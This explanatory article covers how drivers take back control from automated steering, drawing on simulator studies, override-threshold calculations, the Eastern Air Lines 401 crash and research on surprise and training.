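A driver who understands the danger still has to choose between braking, steering and leaving the automation alone. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied how time pressure affects such choices. They first asked 315 people how good or bad they considered outcomes such as saving time or having a collision. They then ran simulator experiments with 54 people each, in which an automated car suggested what to do and drivers knew how often its suggestions were right.

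With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, drivers made choices close to the best ones according to those ratings. With less time, they tended to make simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a possible collision whatever the car suggested. Always swerving away works well if the danger is real, but it makes a false alarm more harmful. The 3.5 seconds applies to spoken suggestions about fairly simple choices, so it isn't a general limit. Still, drivers have little time to use advice when a car drifts out of its lane in 1.9 seconds.

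How people respond also depends on the situation. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator study, braking made up more than 55% of responses in critical takeovers, and accelerating made up more than half in non-critical ones. On the test track, nearly everyone who responded steered. Only six of the 55 drivers who avoided the object braked, and none of those who crashed did.

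### Gaining authority over the control

The driver's choice has no effect until the automation gives up control. Designers usually let the driver override it by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal or button. If the trigger is too sensitive, the driver may take over by accident, and if it isn't sensitive enough, it delays a deliberate takeover.

Suppose a driver rests a hand on the side of a steering wheel with a 20 cm radius, pulling down with a force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-litre carton of milk. This applies a torque of 2 newton metres. Suppose also that a driver who deliberately turns the wheel increases the torque by 10 newton metres per second. Both figures are assumptions, but they show the trade-off:

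| Torque needed to take over | Does the resting hand take over? | Delay before a deliberate turn takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Nm | Yes | 0.1 s |
| 3 Nm | No | 0.3 s |
| 6 Nm | No | 0.6 s |

In the lane-drift example, a driver relying on sight had 0.8 seconds left once the drift became visible. With a 6 Nm threshold, most of that time would pass before the driver had control. The designer could instead keep the threshold low and require the torque to last for a moment, which filters out knocks but not a resting hand.

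Requiring a button press prevents a resting hand from taking over by accident, but people in a hurry may forget to press it, as five monitoring pilots did in Wolfert's landing experiment. Taking over by applying force to the control is more natural, since the driver is already making the movement that will correct the error.

The transfer can also be sudden or gradual. A driver who overrides by force has to push against the automation's torque. If that torque vanishes when the driver reaches the override threshold, the driver's full push acts on the wheel at once and may turn it too far. Fading the automation out avoids the jerk, but a steady one-second fade adds as much wrong steering as half a second at full strength.

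BlueCruise also stays on while the driver steers, as long as the car remains in its lane. This makes small corrections easy, but the driver needs to know whether the automation will resume steering after they let go.

### Eastern Air Lines 401

An accidental takeover is dangerous because it may go unnoticed. On 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 crashed in the Everglades near Miami, killing 101 of the 176 people on board. The crew had set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet while they investigated a nose-gear light that had not come on.

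According to the official 1973 accident report, a pilot could switch off the altitude hold by pushing or pulling the control column. This took 15 pounds of force (67 newtons) with one of the aircraft's two pitch computers and 20 pounds (89 newtons) with the other. The autopilot itself stayed on.

The flight recorder showed a slight downward movement just as the captain told the second officer to go below and check the nose gear. The investigators thought he might have pressed on the column as he turned to speak, but accounts of the crash often state as fact that he bumped it.

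The mode change was easy to miss because the main visual sign was indicator lights going out. A chime sounded when the aircraft had dropped 250 feet, but none of the crew remarked on it. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes of the flight and notice the descent in time.

A resting hand would apply far less than 67 newtons, but someone turning in their seat could easily apply that much. Raising the threshold would have made a deliberate override harder. A clearer signal that the mode had changed would have left the override as easy as before. Sklar and Sarter later tested wrist vibration meant to signal this kind of event.

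### How soon and how far drivers steer

Mole and colleagues measured when drivers took over from silent steering failures and how they corrected them. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car on bends at 8 m/s (29 km/h). They rested their hands loosely on a wheel that moved with the automation, and took over by pulling a paddle behind it. Each person completed 192 trials, and every trial included a steering error, ranging from negligible to severe. In half the trials they also had to listen for target letters.

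Drivers took longer to respond to milder errors, but still had more time left when they took over. For each extra second in the time budget, they waited about 0.64 seconds longer and kept the other 0.36 seconds as a safety margin. The fitted equations give these typical values for drivers without the listening task:

| Time from the error to leaving the road | Response time | Time left at takeover | Largest turn of the wheel in the first correction |
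|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 32° |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s | 20° |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s | 14° |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s | 12° |

The response time ends when the driver pulls the paddle. The wheel reached its largest angle 0.64 seconds later on average, so with the most severe of these errors, the correction peaked about 1.7 seconds into the 2.2 seconds available. Recording only the paddle pull would have underestimated the time drivers took to produce an effective manoeuvre by over half a second.

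The car was still on the road every time a driver took over, but in nine trials it left the road afterwards. Mole and colleagues therefore put the point of no return at about half a second before the car would cross the road edge. They also mention earlier research in which drivers responded to obvious steering failures within one or two seconds but took much longer to steady the car.

Listening for letters made drivers respond slightly later, which left them about 0.1 seconds less to correct the car's path. It also made their first correction about 12% smaller than that of an undistracted driver with the same time left. For a failure that gives drivers two seconds to respond, the model predicts that an undistracted driver would leave the lane 1.3% of the time and a distracted one 4.4% of the time.

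Louw and colleagues (2019), whose experiment Mole and colleagues cite, similarly found that drivers responded more slowly and less consistently to silent failures on straight roads than on bends, where the failures were more critical. In the Leeds experiment, the same person's responses varied more from trial to trial than average responses varied between people, so averages obscure much of the inconsistency, and selecting quick supervisors would remove only part of the risk.

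The steering wheel in the Leeds experiment moved in every trial, so the results don't show how much feeling that movement helped. The simulator stayed still, and drivers therefore couldn't feel the car turning.

### Surprise and over-correction

These drivers knew that an error was coming within 15 seconds. According to a meta-analysis that Mole and colleagues cite, drivers respond to an unexpected takeover request about a second later than drivers who have already experienced one. In the lane-drift example, the Leeds equations predict that a driver would take over after 0.9 seconds, with 1.0 seconds left. A one-second delay from surprise would use up that remaining second. When Mole and colleagues added a second to their own predictions, more than 75% of failures on typical rural and motorway bends ended with the car leaving its lane.

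Surprise is a mismatch between what someone expects and what happens, while startle is a reflex to something sudden and intense. An automation error can cause surprise without startle if it develops quietly. A strong haptic alert can then startle the surprised driver just when they need to move accurately. This may have happened to the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407.

A driver who responds late also has to make a larger correction. Large corrections are riskier at high speed, because the same turn of the wheel produces nearly five times as much sideways acceleration at 108 km/h as at 50 km/h.

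Before each crash in the NTSB report, the driver ahead avoided the obstacle. In San Antonio, the driver ahead of the Ford avoided the Honda and kept control of her car, making a lane change she described as faster than usual but not jerky. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead swerved around the stationary cars but lost control and hit the barriers.

### Practising for a failure that rarely comes

Information alone does not seem to prepare people well. Sixty of the 76 drivers on the test track had received detailed classroom training on the automation's limits and the other 16 had received written instructions, but more than a quarter of the 76 still crashed.

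Ordinary driving provides too little practice to make up for this. A participant at Leeds experienced 192 steering errors in about an hour. A driver whose car makes one dangerous steering error every 100 hours would need 19,200 hours to experience as many, which is more than 50 years at an hour a day.

A simulator could provide this practice much faster, but trainees who expect an error in every session may learn only how to steer. To address what went wrong on the test track, training would have to include long periods in which the automation works well, followed by a hazard it ignores, so that drivers experience waiting for the automation to act when it won't. Neither the Leeds experiment nor the test-track experiments examined whether such training works or how long its effects last.
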